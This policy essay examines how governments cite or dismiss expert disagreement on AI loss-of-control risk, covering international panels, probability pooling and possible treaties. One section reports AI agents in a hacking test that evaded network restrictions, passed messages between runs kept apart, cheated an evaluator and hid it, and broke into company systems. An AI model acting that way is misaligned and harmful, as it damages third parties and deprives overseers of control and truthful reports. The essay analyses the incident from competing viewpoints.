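A government under pressure can offer measures that sound responsible but restrain nobody. Trump's task force has 120 days to make recommendations. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials would rather have outside audits and direct reports to company boards than new legislation, because they believe securities law would make companies take the findings seriously. The Commerce Department also runs voluntary reviews, which have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

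These measures have some value. The audits and reviews are voluntary, but otherwise resemble the evidence-producing rules that Casper and colleagues want. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for investment in research on how AI models work and how to control them, which officials would have had little reason to include if they thought loss of control was impossible. But like the acid rain programme, the plan did not specify what findings would lead to limits.

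Joint declarations can serve the same purpose. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025 but endorsed the Delhi Declaration a year later, along with China and the EU. The declaration is not binding, and Kratsios had repeated at the same summit that the administration totally rejects "global governance of AI". The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept a binding commitment. Washington and Beijing's later agreement to hold talks on superintelligence is similarly weak evidence.

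China prefers to offer training and technology. At the Security Council debate in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu promised developing countries 200 programmes on AI and the digital economy. Such help meets a need, since most countries have few people who can test an advanced model, but it does not limit what Chinese laboratories may build.

### Denial, sovereignty and the race with China

The most common American reasons for refusing commitments do not involve expert disagreement. Asked on 10 September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, Trump replied, "No, I don't have any." Constantin reports that he worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the race, and that he put its lead over China at about a year. On the day of his summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which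 The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as opposition to guardrails.

Trump denied the danger, so he had no need to exaggerate the uncertainty about it, and his remarks are not strategic doubt in the strict sense. He was also more confident than the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was about 0.1% rather than zero.

American conduct towards the UN's scientific panel is a useful test because the panel only reviews research and cannot regulate anyone. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. The United States did not demand a vote, although it demanded one that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, it demanded a vote on the appointment of the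 panel's 40 members.

The UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American representative cited sovereignty, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records no American complaint about the state of the science.

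Only Britain raised the issue of differences of opinion. It voted in favour, and asked the panel's members to agree on how to manage their disagreements and to publish the procedure. Ukraine abstained for yet another reason, accusing the Russian nominee of links to the Russian state.

The United States also withdrew its support from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. It had backed the first edition in January 2025. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the US government had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to endorse the final version. The government gave no public reason. It might have disliked the findings, or it might have been avoiding international bodies, as it did when it left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

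A government may also refuse to sign a statement because it wants the statement to go further. Britain joined the United States in rejecting the Paris statement in February 2025, but said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain's refusal was therefore not a sign of scepticism about AI risk.

### Divisions inside the White House

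Trump's public confidence hid a dispute among his advisers. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as divided even while it asked other countries to follow its lead. By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

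Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government not to interfere (Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), summarising an article in *The Atlantic*). In October, Curi reported that Sacks and the Pentagon official Emil Michael were among those who feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. These advisers disagreed mainly about how regulation would affect American industry, and none of the reports describes them comparing scientists' risk estimates.

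The division matters abroad because other governments have to guess which group will prevail, and the answer can change quickly. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Wiles, who had coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months, has since left her post. A Chinese official who had reason to trust her influence in September would have had to reassess which group was likely to prevail.

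The Trump administration has not applied the argument about China consistently either. On 16 November the White House ordered the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Hours later Trump said that he understood "both sides" and that acting could cause "a blow-up with China", according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). He seems willing to weigh staying ahead of China against trade and good relations, so that aim need not rule out every safety agreement.

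### China's two messages

Xi's appeal for human control at the September summit made China look like the more cautious power. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought the contrast made the Trump administration look isolated. China had used similar language in 2025, when Ma told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control. A framework that Chinese regulators helped publish that September listed preventing a loss of control among its principles.

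Yet China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* said that experts had refuted the doomsday theory. Beijing may still think that the danger is real but manageable under state supervision, and object only to warnings that American companies could use to justify keeping technology from China. Amodei also wanted to keep restrictions on chip sales.

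They also suit China's interests. In the same speech in 2025, Ma called for the removal of technological barriers and for the UN to play the central role in governing AI. China has many allies at the UN, and the United States would have only one vote in the General Assembly. After the vote on the scientific panel, China asked the panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which would leave them less time to study loss of control. This doesn't make Xi's statement insincere, but a Chinese offer to delay or inspect its own most capable models would be a better indication of what he believes.

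### Governments that cite the alarmed experts

Other governments also choose which experts to cite. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament. She used it to support common global rules and an international panel of scientists. She did not mention that prominent researchers had refused to sign it. The Commission called for global rules again in September 2026, the same week that Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings.

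Critics say this alarm also serves European interests, because strict rules give Brussels influence over an industry in which Europe has few leading companies, and most of the cost falls on American ones. Kratsios more broadly accuses officials of using risk as an excuse for "bureaucratic management and centralization".

Officials may also repeat dramatic claims they have not checked. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. When asked for its evidence, the Commission pointed to remarks by AI executives, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A group of scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, arguing that it rested on marketing. Capabilities have since advanced so much that the forecast looks much better than its critics expected, but the critics were right that a government should not rely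 on companies' descriptions of their own products.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months because the technical standards were not ready. Businesses had lobbied hard for a delay. The Commission can evidently accept the case for waiting when rules become expensive for European companies, so its conduct cannot be explained simply as a regulator seeking power.

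### Applying the tests

The same three questions apply whether a government warns about misalignment or offers reassurance. If it cites alarmed experts, the first question is whether it says what evidence would make it less concerned.

| | Says what evidence would change its policy | Funds the search for evidence | Applies the same standard elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | No | Partly: it supports safety research and voluntary reviews, but opposed the UN panel | No: it acts on uncertain forecasts about a Chinese victory |
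| Chinese government | No | Partly: it supports the UN panel, but wants a focus on capacity-building | No: it screens chatbots' political content without waiting for scientists to agree on the harm |
| European Commission | Partly: developers can argue that a model above the AI Act's computing threshold is not especially dangerous | Yes: its AI Office has staff and powers to evaluate models | Doubtful: it has repeated executives' forecasts without independent evidence |

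The American administration considers an enormous national effort justified because a one-year lead in AI might decide the balance of power, and losing it might be disastrous. Nobody can show either claim scientifically, and experts disagree about both. The administration is entitled to plan for a danger it cannot prove, but it then needs a better objection to planning for a loss of control over AI than that the risk is speculative.

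Its defenders can argue that the United States has evidence of China's ambitions, such as China's spending and military plans, but has never seen an AI system permanently escape human control. The difference is real, but the argument would be more persuasive if the administration said what kind of incident would count as evidence. The task force could do so in its recommendations, due in early 2027.

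## How international scientific panels report disagreement

Governments can choose experts whose views suit them partly because nobody speaks for the whole field. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the UN's scientific panel on AI could make this harder by giving every government the same account of the science. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and in both roles he has to describe a danger that his contributors disagree about.

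### Agreed text, range or dissent

Suppose ten scientists on a panel estimate the chance of a severe loss of control this century. Four say 0.1%, three say 5% and three say 30%.

The panel could publish only what all ten members accept, perhaps that a severe loss of control "cannot be ruled out". Governments would find that statement hard to reject, but it would not require them to do anything. Agreed wording is more useful when governments have helped to negotiate it. In Madrid in 1995, delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) argued at length over one adjective before accepting that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. The word was mild, but oil-exporting states had taken part in the discussions, so they could not easily disown it during the Kyoto negotiations.

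The panel could instead report a range, from 0.1% to 30%. Readers would see how far apart the members are, though not how many hold each view. A range helps governments most when both ends support the same decision. For decades climate scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and even the lower figure was a reason for concern. The two ends of the AI range, however, support opposite decisions. In the earlier example of two racing states, a government would race if it put the risk at 0.1% and hold back if it put the risk at 30%, whatever its rival did, and it could cite the panel to justify either choice.

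Putting the estimates into words can hide large differences between them. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. Seven of the ten scientists could therefore sign a sentence calling a severe loss of control very unlikely, even though three of those seven think it is fifty times as probable as the other four do.

The panel could instead print its members' dissents. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences did this in 1980, when it could not agree on how many cancers low doses of radiation cause. Its chairman, Edward Radford, wrote that the committee's estimates were too low, and another member, Harald Rossi, wrote that they were too high. Readers could see that the official figures were a compromise between rival theories of how the risk rises with the dose. But every dissent gives governments an eminent scientist to quote, and a lone dissenter may get as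 much space as everyone else together. On the imaginary AI panel, six members might write that the risk is at least 5%, while the other four explained why they thought it was far smaller. If the four also named the questions their disagreement depended on, governments would know which research was worth funding.

### Who writes and who approves

The three bodies give governments very different roles.

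| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | A team of over 30, led by Bengio | 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity | Large teams of scientists |
| Role of governments | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members but does not review their findings | Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
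| Final say | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible | The members, under rules that their leaders must devise | Governments on the summary, scientists on the evidence |
| Time per report | About a year | A year, with short briefs in between | Six to seven years |

The UN panel's independence from governments was a compromise. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and more say over nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the founding resolution did not explain how the panel should set its rules. According to Euronews (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres put forward the 40 members after UN bodies reviewed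 more than 2,600 candidates. The members have had to work out their own procedures, mostly in online meetings.

This arrangement lets the panel publish quickly and without negotiating the wording with delegates. But no government has endorsed the text, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. Oweke also points out that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

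Bengio and colleagues included critics of the extinction debate in producing the International AI Safety Report. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and the senior advisers included his co-author Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Geoffrey Hinton was also a senior adviser, so people who disagree about loss of control had a chance to object to the wording. According to a disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of any particular contributor, so being listed does not imply agreement with it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts. China nominated an adviser, but the United States, which declined to endorse this edition, is not listed among the countries that nominated one.

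Bengio led the work on both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, so the two are less independent of each other than they look. If they reach similar conclusions, a diplomat may count these as two separate confirmations.

### Loss of control since 2024

The International AI Safety Report has always described the range of expert opinion on loss of control in words rather than numbers. The interim report of May 2024 sorted experts into three groups: those who thought loss-of-control scenarios implausible, those who thought them likely, and those who thought them improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. It attributed the unresolved disagreement partly to the lack of an agreed method for assessing how likely these scenarios are. The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the three groups but described the third as considering the likelihood modest rather than low.

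The 2026 edition divides experts into only two groups. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly", with some experts finding the scenarios "implausible" and others finding them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because they could be so severe. A scientist who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can now both fall in the second group. The new wording shows that both think the risk merits attention, which helps a government decide whether to consider it at all. It is less useful for deciding how much to give up, because it no longer separates 1% from 50%.

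The 2026 text attributes the disagreement among experts to differing views on its three conditions for a loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. Some sceptics think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The text gives the reasons for dissent, as a minority statement would, but not the number of contributors who accept them.

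Bengio and colleagues write that governments must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous", and warn that managing it could require a lot of preparation in advance. Quoting only the words "unusually ambiguous" would turn this advice to prepare despite uncertainty into a reason to wait. The nature of the risk is ambiguous in that experts have not agreed on which combination of abilities would be enough for a loss of control, so they could watch the same model improve and still disagree about whether the danger had grown.

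Bengio and colleagues could have given numbers for loss of control, but their section on it has neither forecasts nor scenarios. They used both for the future abilities of AI, working with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts and with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Leaving out a percentage is defensible, because answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. But governments that want one will find it elsewhere, probably from whichever expert they already trust.

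### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven fields, including economics, human rights and child safety, but leaves out military uses. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, notes that the panel found the evidence on some subjects, such as AI's effect on the wider economy, too uneven for firm conclusions. Guterres was less reserved at the launch, where he said "We can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations transcript.

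The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report smoothed over the disagreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point". A government reading that sentence learns that the 40 experts disagree about something, but not whether it is extinction or farming. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain what counts as consensus, present competing views with the grounds for each, and use consistent language for the strength of the evidence. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from its opponents.

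An agreed definition can hide a disagreement. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the UN panel's definition of AI, which all 40 experts accepted, leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Yet elsewhere in its report, the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms. If Salvaggio is right, the experts arrived at a neutral-sounding definition by omitting what mattered most for deciding who is responsible.

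### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises what OpenAI's agents did between May and July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

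On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models (Scientific American).

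The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, using both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control, and that all three had now met "in a real system, not a laboratory":

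- **A misaligned goal.** The agents pursued success in their tests by means that OpenAI did not intend.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They were good enough at hacking to break into a real company.
- **An environment that allows it.** OpenAI's restrictions on network access had gaps that the agents could use.

These conditions closely match those Bengio and colleagues set out in February, when they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The agents had improved, but some of the apparent change comes from a different definition of loss of control. In February, the term meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Since people did stop the agents, the incident could fit the panel's definition but not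 the earlier one. An official who compared the two documents without noticing the different definitions might think Bengio had reversed his position within seven months.

The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, estimate its probability or say when it might come, but it also did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The brief says some experts find human marginalisation or extinction "plausible", while others dismiss these outcomes as "highly unlikely". This wording leaves the size of the disagreement unclear because the two descriptions do not conflict. Most people would call a 1% chance of extinction both plausible and highly unlikely.

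### The case for an ordinary security failure

Many commentators think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, points out that the test was meant to see whether agents could get past restrictions and hack into servers without human help. They did, and Newport blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" for letting them reach a real company. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

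The panel accepted much of this, describing overlooked cybersecurity basics as the "default interpretation" and the immediate lesson. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think this emphasis understates OpenAI's responsibility. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules. They would hold the company legally liable, which doesn't require a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. The panel also considered liability, but warned that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and who should pay for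 losses larger than one company can cover.

Other observers see what alignment researchers had predicted. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a textbook case of an AI that tried to succeed at its task in ways its creators had not intended.

Poor security and misalignment are compatible explanations, because an agent can look for security flaws that a careless company has failed to fix. Newport's account, like LeCun's, explains the hacking better than it does the concealment that Hinton pointed out. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' messages merely reflect their training data and the context, and don't prove intentions. That is a fair warning, but concealment makes agents harder to supervise whether or not they intend anything by it.

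### Members' remarks and conflicts of interest

The remarks by panel members that the *Global Times* presented as a rebuttal of the doomsday theory came from an event in New York on the day the brief came out. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, shows that Joëlle Barral was answering a question about warnings such as Jacob Coxon's when she said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa criticised both extremes and also warned against turning a more complicated truth into "ideology".

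Bengio warned that if one side shouts very loudly, "someone else can also shout very loudly". He asked for a rational global discussion of the uncertainty and severity of the risks.

The panel's own press release that day described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". The panel had not published its members' individual views, so a newspaper could easily present a few remarks as the panel's verdict.

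Critics have also questioned the members' independence. According to Oweke, four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Ukraine complained, among other things, that the Russian nominee helped run a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues noted in July that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions, or published declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence.

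The most serious complaint came four days after the brief, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This does not show that the donors changed any of the findings, and it is unclear which way they would want to change them. Investors in AI companies might prefer a reassuring report or, if sceptics such as Andrew Ng are right, an alarming one that led to rules against smaller competitors.

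The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Those rules guard against pressure from UN officials, but they don't cover donors or members' other jobs. Bengio's own interest is at least public, since the panel's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, whose alternative to AI agents could benefit from the doubts the brief raises about how companies train those agents. Other scientific bodies have stronger safeguards. The European Medicines Agency publishes its members' disclosures in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews its own members' disclosures in confidence.

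### Does separating evidence from inference help?

By separating evidence from inference, the panel has narrowed the dispute about what happened. Newport, Tucker and colleagues, Astral Codex Ten and the panel all accept that OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into another company. A year earlier, a sceptic could reasonably have asked for an example of such behaviour outside the laboratory.

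Observation is hard to keep separate from inference, however. Bengio listed a misaligned goal among the conditions that had come together, but critics who blame poor security dispute that the agents had one. The panel tried to avoid this problem by explaining that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but, as Tucker and colleagues point out, it then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. Haldar, criticising similar language in another account of the incident, recommends the dry style of an air-crash investigation. Investigators using that style would list the commands each agent ran and what it sent to the others, and argue about motives in a separate chapter.

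Most of the disagreement is now about what to infer from the facts. There is a large gap between an incident that people stopped with little damage and one that nobody can stop. The sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about the size of that gap, and the events of last summer provide little evidence about it. A sceptic can accept every fact in the brief and barely change a risk estimate of 0.1%.

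Shifting the dispute to why agents escape can still make it easier to study, because the explanations lead to different predictions. If careless security was the whole problem, agents should stop escaping once companies isolate them properly. If training gives agents unintended goals, some will look for new gaps in better-designed tests and may become harder to catch. Later intrusions by OpenAI's agents, some of which came after new safeguards, are modest evidence for the second prediction, although the safeguards may just have been poor.

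The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. It could record how many of the 40 members accept each inference from the incident, and why. Newspapers would then find it harder to present Barral's dislike of fear as an assessment of the danger, and a government that sided with the minority would have to admit it was doing so.

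## Commitments that do not need agreed probabilities

A scientific panel can report how many experts hold each view, but a government still has to choose a policy. It can combine the experts' risk estimates into one number and act on that, or look for measures that make sense whichever expert is right. Combining the estimates works badly when they differ as much as they do for AI.

### Five estimates and three policies

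Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one number by a stated rule. Suppose five advisers put the chance that an AI race ends in catastrophe at 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. In the earlier example of two racing states, regardless of what its rival did, a government did best to hold back if the risk was above 10% and to race if it was below 2.5%. Between those thresholds, it held back only if it trusted its rival enough to hold back too.

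| Pooling rule | Method | Result | Policy in the two-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the estimates and divide by five | 13.2% | Hold back |
| Median | Take the middle estimate | 5% | Hold back if the rival is more than one-third likely to |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the estimates and take the fifth root | 0.8% | Race |

An official who wants a particular policy can therefore get it by choosing the rule, without disputing anything the advisers said.

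The arithmetic mean makes sense if the government thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50%, a one-in-five chance that it is 10%, and so on, for an overall risk of 13.2%. But the most worried adviser supplies 10 of those 13.2 percentage points. If that adviser lowered their estimate to 20%, the mean would fall to 7.2%, and the government would no longer be willing to hold back regardless of what its rival did.

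The least worried adviser has the most influence on the geometric mean. If that adviser's estimate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is still a very small risk, the geometric mean would rise from 0.8% to 3.0%, and the government would leave the range where it always races. The arithmetic mean would barely move. If any one adviser answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other four thought.

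Statisticians usually apply this rule to odds rather than probabilities, which here gives 0.9% and the same policy. They have good reason to use it, since Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a method based on averaging the logarithms of odds predicted world events better than the ordinary mean did. However, those forecasts could be scored because the outcomes were soon known, and nobody can check in that way whether one in a million is a better estimate than one in a thousand.

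The median avoids both problems, but it depends heavily on which advisers the government consults. If the government replaced the adviser at 10% with a second sceptic at 0.1%, the median would drop from 5% to 1%, and the recommendation would change to racing.

For a single decision, the arithmetic mean is the easiest rule to defend, provided the advisers are equally credible, but the worried and sceptical camps disagree about whether they are. A government could sensibly calculate all three numbers and check whether they lead to the same policy. If they don't, as here, the policy depends on the choice of rule when it should depend on evidence.

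### The dispute over using probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these numbers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and observation. Human extinction from AI has no past cases or tested theory to draw on, so estimates of its probability rest only on the third way, personal judgement.

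A good forecasting record cannot confirm that judgement either, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold and still have an excellent record. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the stated probability when an event does not happen. Saying 1% when the right answer is 0.01% then adds only 0.0001 points to the penalty. Saying 40% instead of 30% about an ordinary event that does not happen adds 0.07, or 700 times as much.

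Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government owes people a reason they can examine when it restricts their freedom. They consider several experts' feeling that the risk is about 10% a weak reason. They support policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including estimates close to zero, and oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these could make the danger worse.

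A worried scientist can answer that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. In the two-state example, a government that races while its rival holds back is behaving as if the risk were below 2.5%, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for 10%. Governments also act on personal judgements in other fields. In 2011 President Obama's advisers reportedly put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that intelligence analysts make many similar judgements and learn from the results.

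Their argument is a strong one against putting 5% into a formula and following the result, but a much weaker one for carrying on as before, since that policy also needs a justification.

The precautionary reply is that an unknown risk of an irreversible disaster is itself a reason to act. Governments accepted a version of this principle for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can make the idea precise by choosing the policy it would regret least if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose, in the two-state example, that the rival is holding back. If the danger is imaginary, a state that also holds back gives up a gain of 2. If the true risk is 50%, a state that races can expect to end up 38 worse off than if it had held back.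 Under this rule the state should hold back, because that choice carries the smaller possible regret, and nobody has to estimate how likely either case is.

But restraint can also have terrible results. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because each carries some risk. A slowdown might delay a cure for a common disease or allow a less careful country to dominate the rest. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 2, a state that held back when the danger was not real would regret losing 20. A state that raced when the risk was 50% could expect to lose 20 compared with holding back. The two regrets are equal, so the rule would not favor either choice.

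Scientists worried about misalignment will say that extinction is worse than any delay because nobody could correct the mistake. This argument holds when delay would postpone a medicine, although the harm would also be irreversible for patients who died waiting. It is weaker when delay could lead to domination by a rival, which many officials in Washington and Beijing would also regard as irreversible. The case for precaution is strongest for measures that have small downsides and that governments can undo.

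### Four kinds of agreement

An agreement can be worth signing even if no catastrophe was ever coming, for example because it stops an ordinary cyberattack from turning into a diplomatic crisis. Let *C* be what the agreement costs a state, *S* the benefits it brings apart from preventing catastrophe, *H* the harm of a catastrophe, and *r* the share of the risk that the agreement removes. A state whose risk estimate is *p* gains by signing when

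*S* + *r* × *p* × *H* > *C*, so *p* > (*C* − *S*) / (*r* × *H*).

The following table uses invented numbers, with a catastrophe costing 100.

| Agreement | Cost | Other benefits | Share of risk removed | Risk estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% | None |
| Shared testing methods | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10% | Above 1% |
| A limit after an agreed trigger | 5 | 0 | 50% | Above 10%, but only once the trigger occurs |
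| A halt to development | 8 | 0 | 80% | Above 10% now |

A state that considers loss of control impossible still has reasons to want notification of AI incidents. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt call might prevent retaliation, whatever either side thinks about the risk of extinction. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, although both continued to build more of them.

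The dispute could return when officials have to decide whether an incident qualifies. Critics of OpenAI saw the Hugging Face intrusion as poor security, while others saw misalignment. If the agreement covered only "loss of control", a government that blamed poor security could say nothing. Negotiators could avoid this by listing observable events, such as an AI agent entering a foreign computer system without permission, and leaving the cause for later. Even a clear duty to call doesn't guarantee that the other government will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

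Shared testing methods would let two countries measure the same ability in the same way. Sceptics who worry about criminals could learn whether a model helps people write malicious software, and those who think the fears are exaggerated could try to show it. Sharing tests is riskier than notification because a good test can expose weaknesses or give developers a target to train towards. Governments might also agree on every score and still disagree about what it means. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognised the test, and the adversarial collaboration showed how differently the two camps treat such evidence.

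A limit that takes effect only after an agreed trigger looks like a natural compromise, since sceptics don't expect the trigger to occur. The medians from the adversarial collaboration show both its appeal and its weakness. Suppose the trigger is testers finding AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and said they would then put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1%. The concerned participants gave 25% for both. For a limit that costs 5 and removes half the risk, the results are:

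- **Sceptical state.** The limit would be worth 0.5 once triggered, a net loss of 4.5. Since the state sees only a 1% chance of that, signing costs it 0.045 on average.
- **Worried state.** The limit would be worth 12.5 once triggered, a net gain of 7.5. With a 25% chance of that, signing is worth about 1.9.

The worried state could easily compensate the sceptical one with a small trade concession. But if testers do find such a system, the sceptical state's expected loss becomes a hundred times larger than when it signed, giving it a strong reason to argue that the AI only seemed to avoid shutdown or that the testers made a mistake. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by making the first limit less demanding. In this example, a sceptical state would still accept a limit after the trigger if its loss from complying were less than 0.5, which might allow for stricter isolation of the most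 capable models but not a long pause in building them.

Governments could also decide in advance who judges whether a trigger has been met. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed a single participant to start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this process in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were legally back in force.

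An event such as a destructive escape would be harder to deny than a laboratory result, but the damage would already be done. The state where it happened would also usually learn of it first and might be tempted to hide it.

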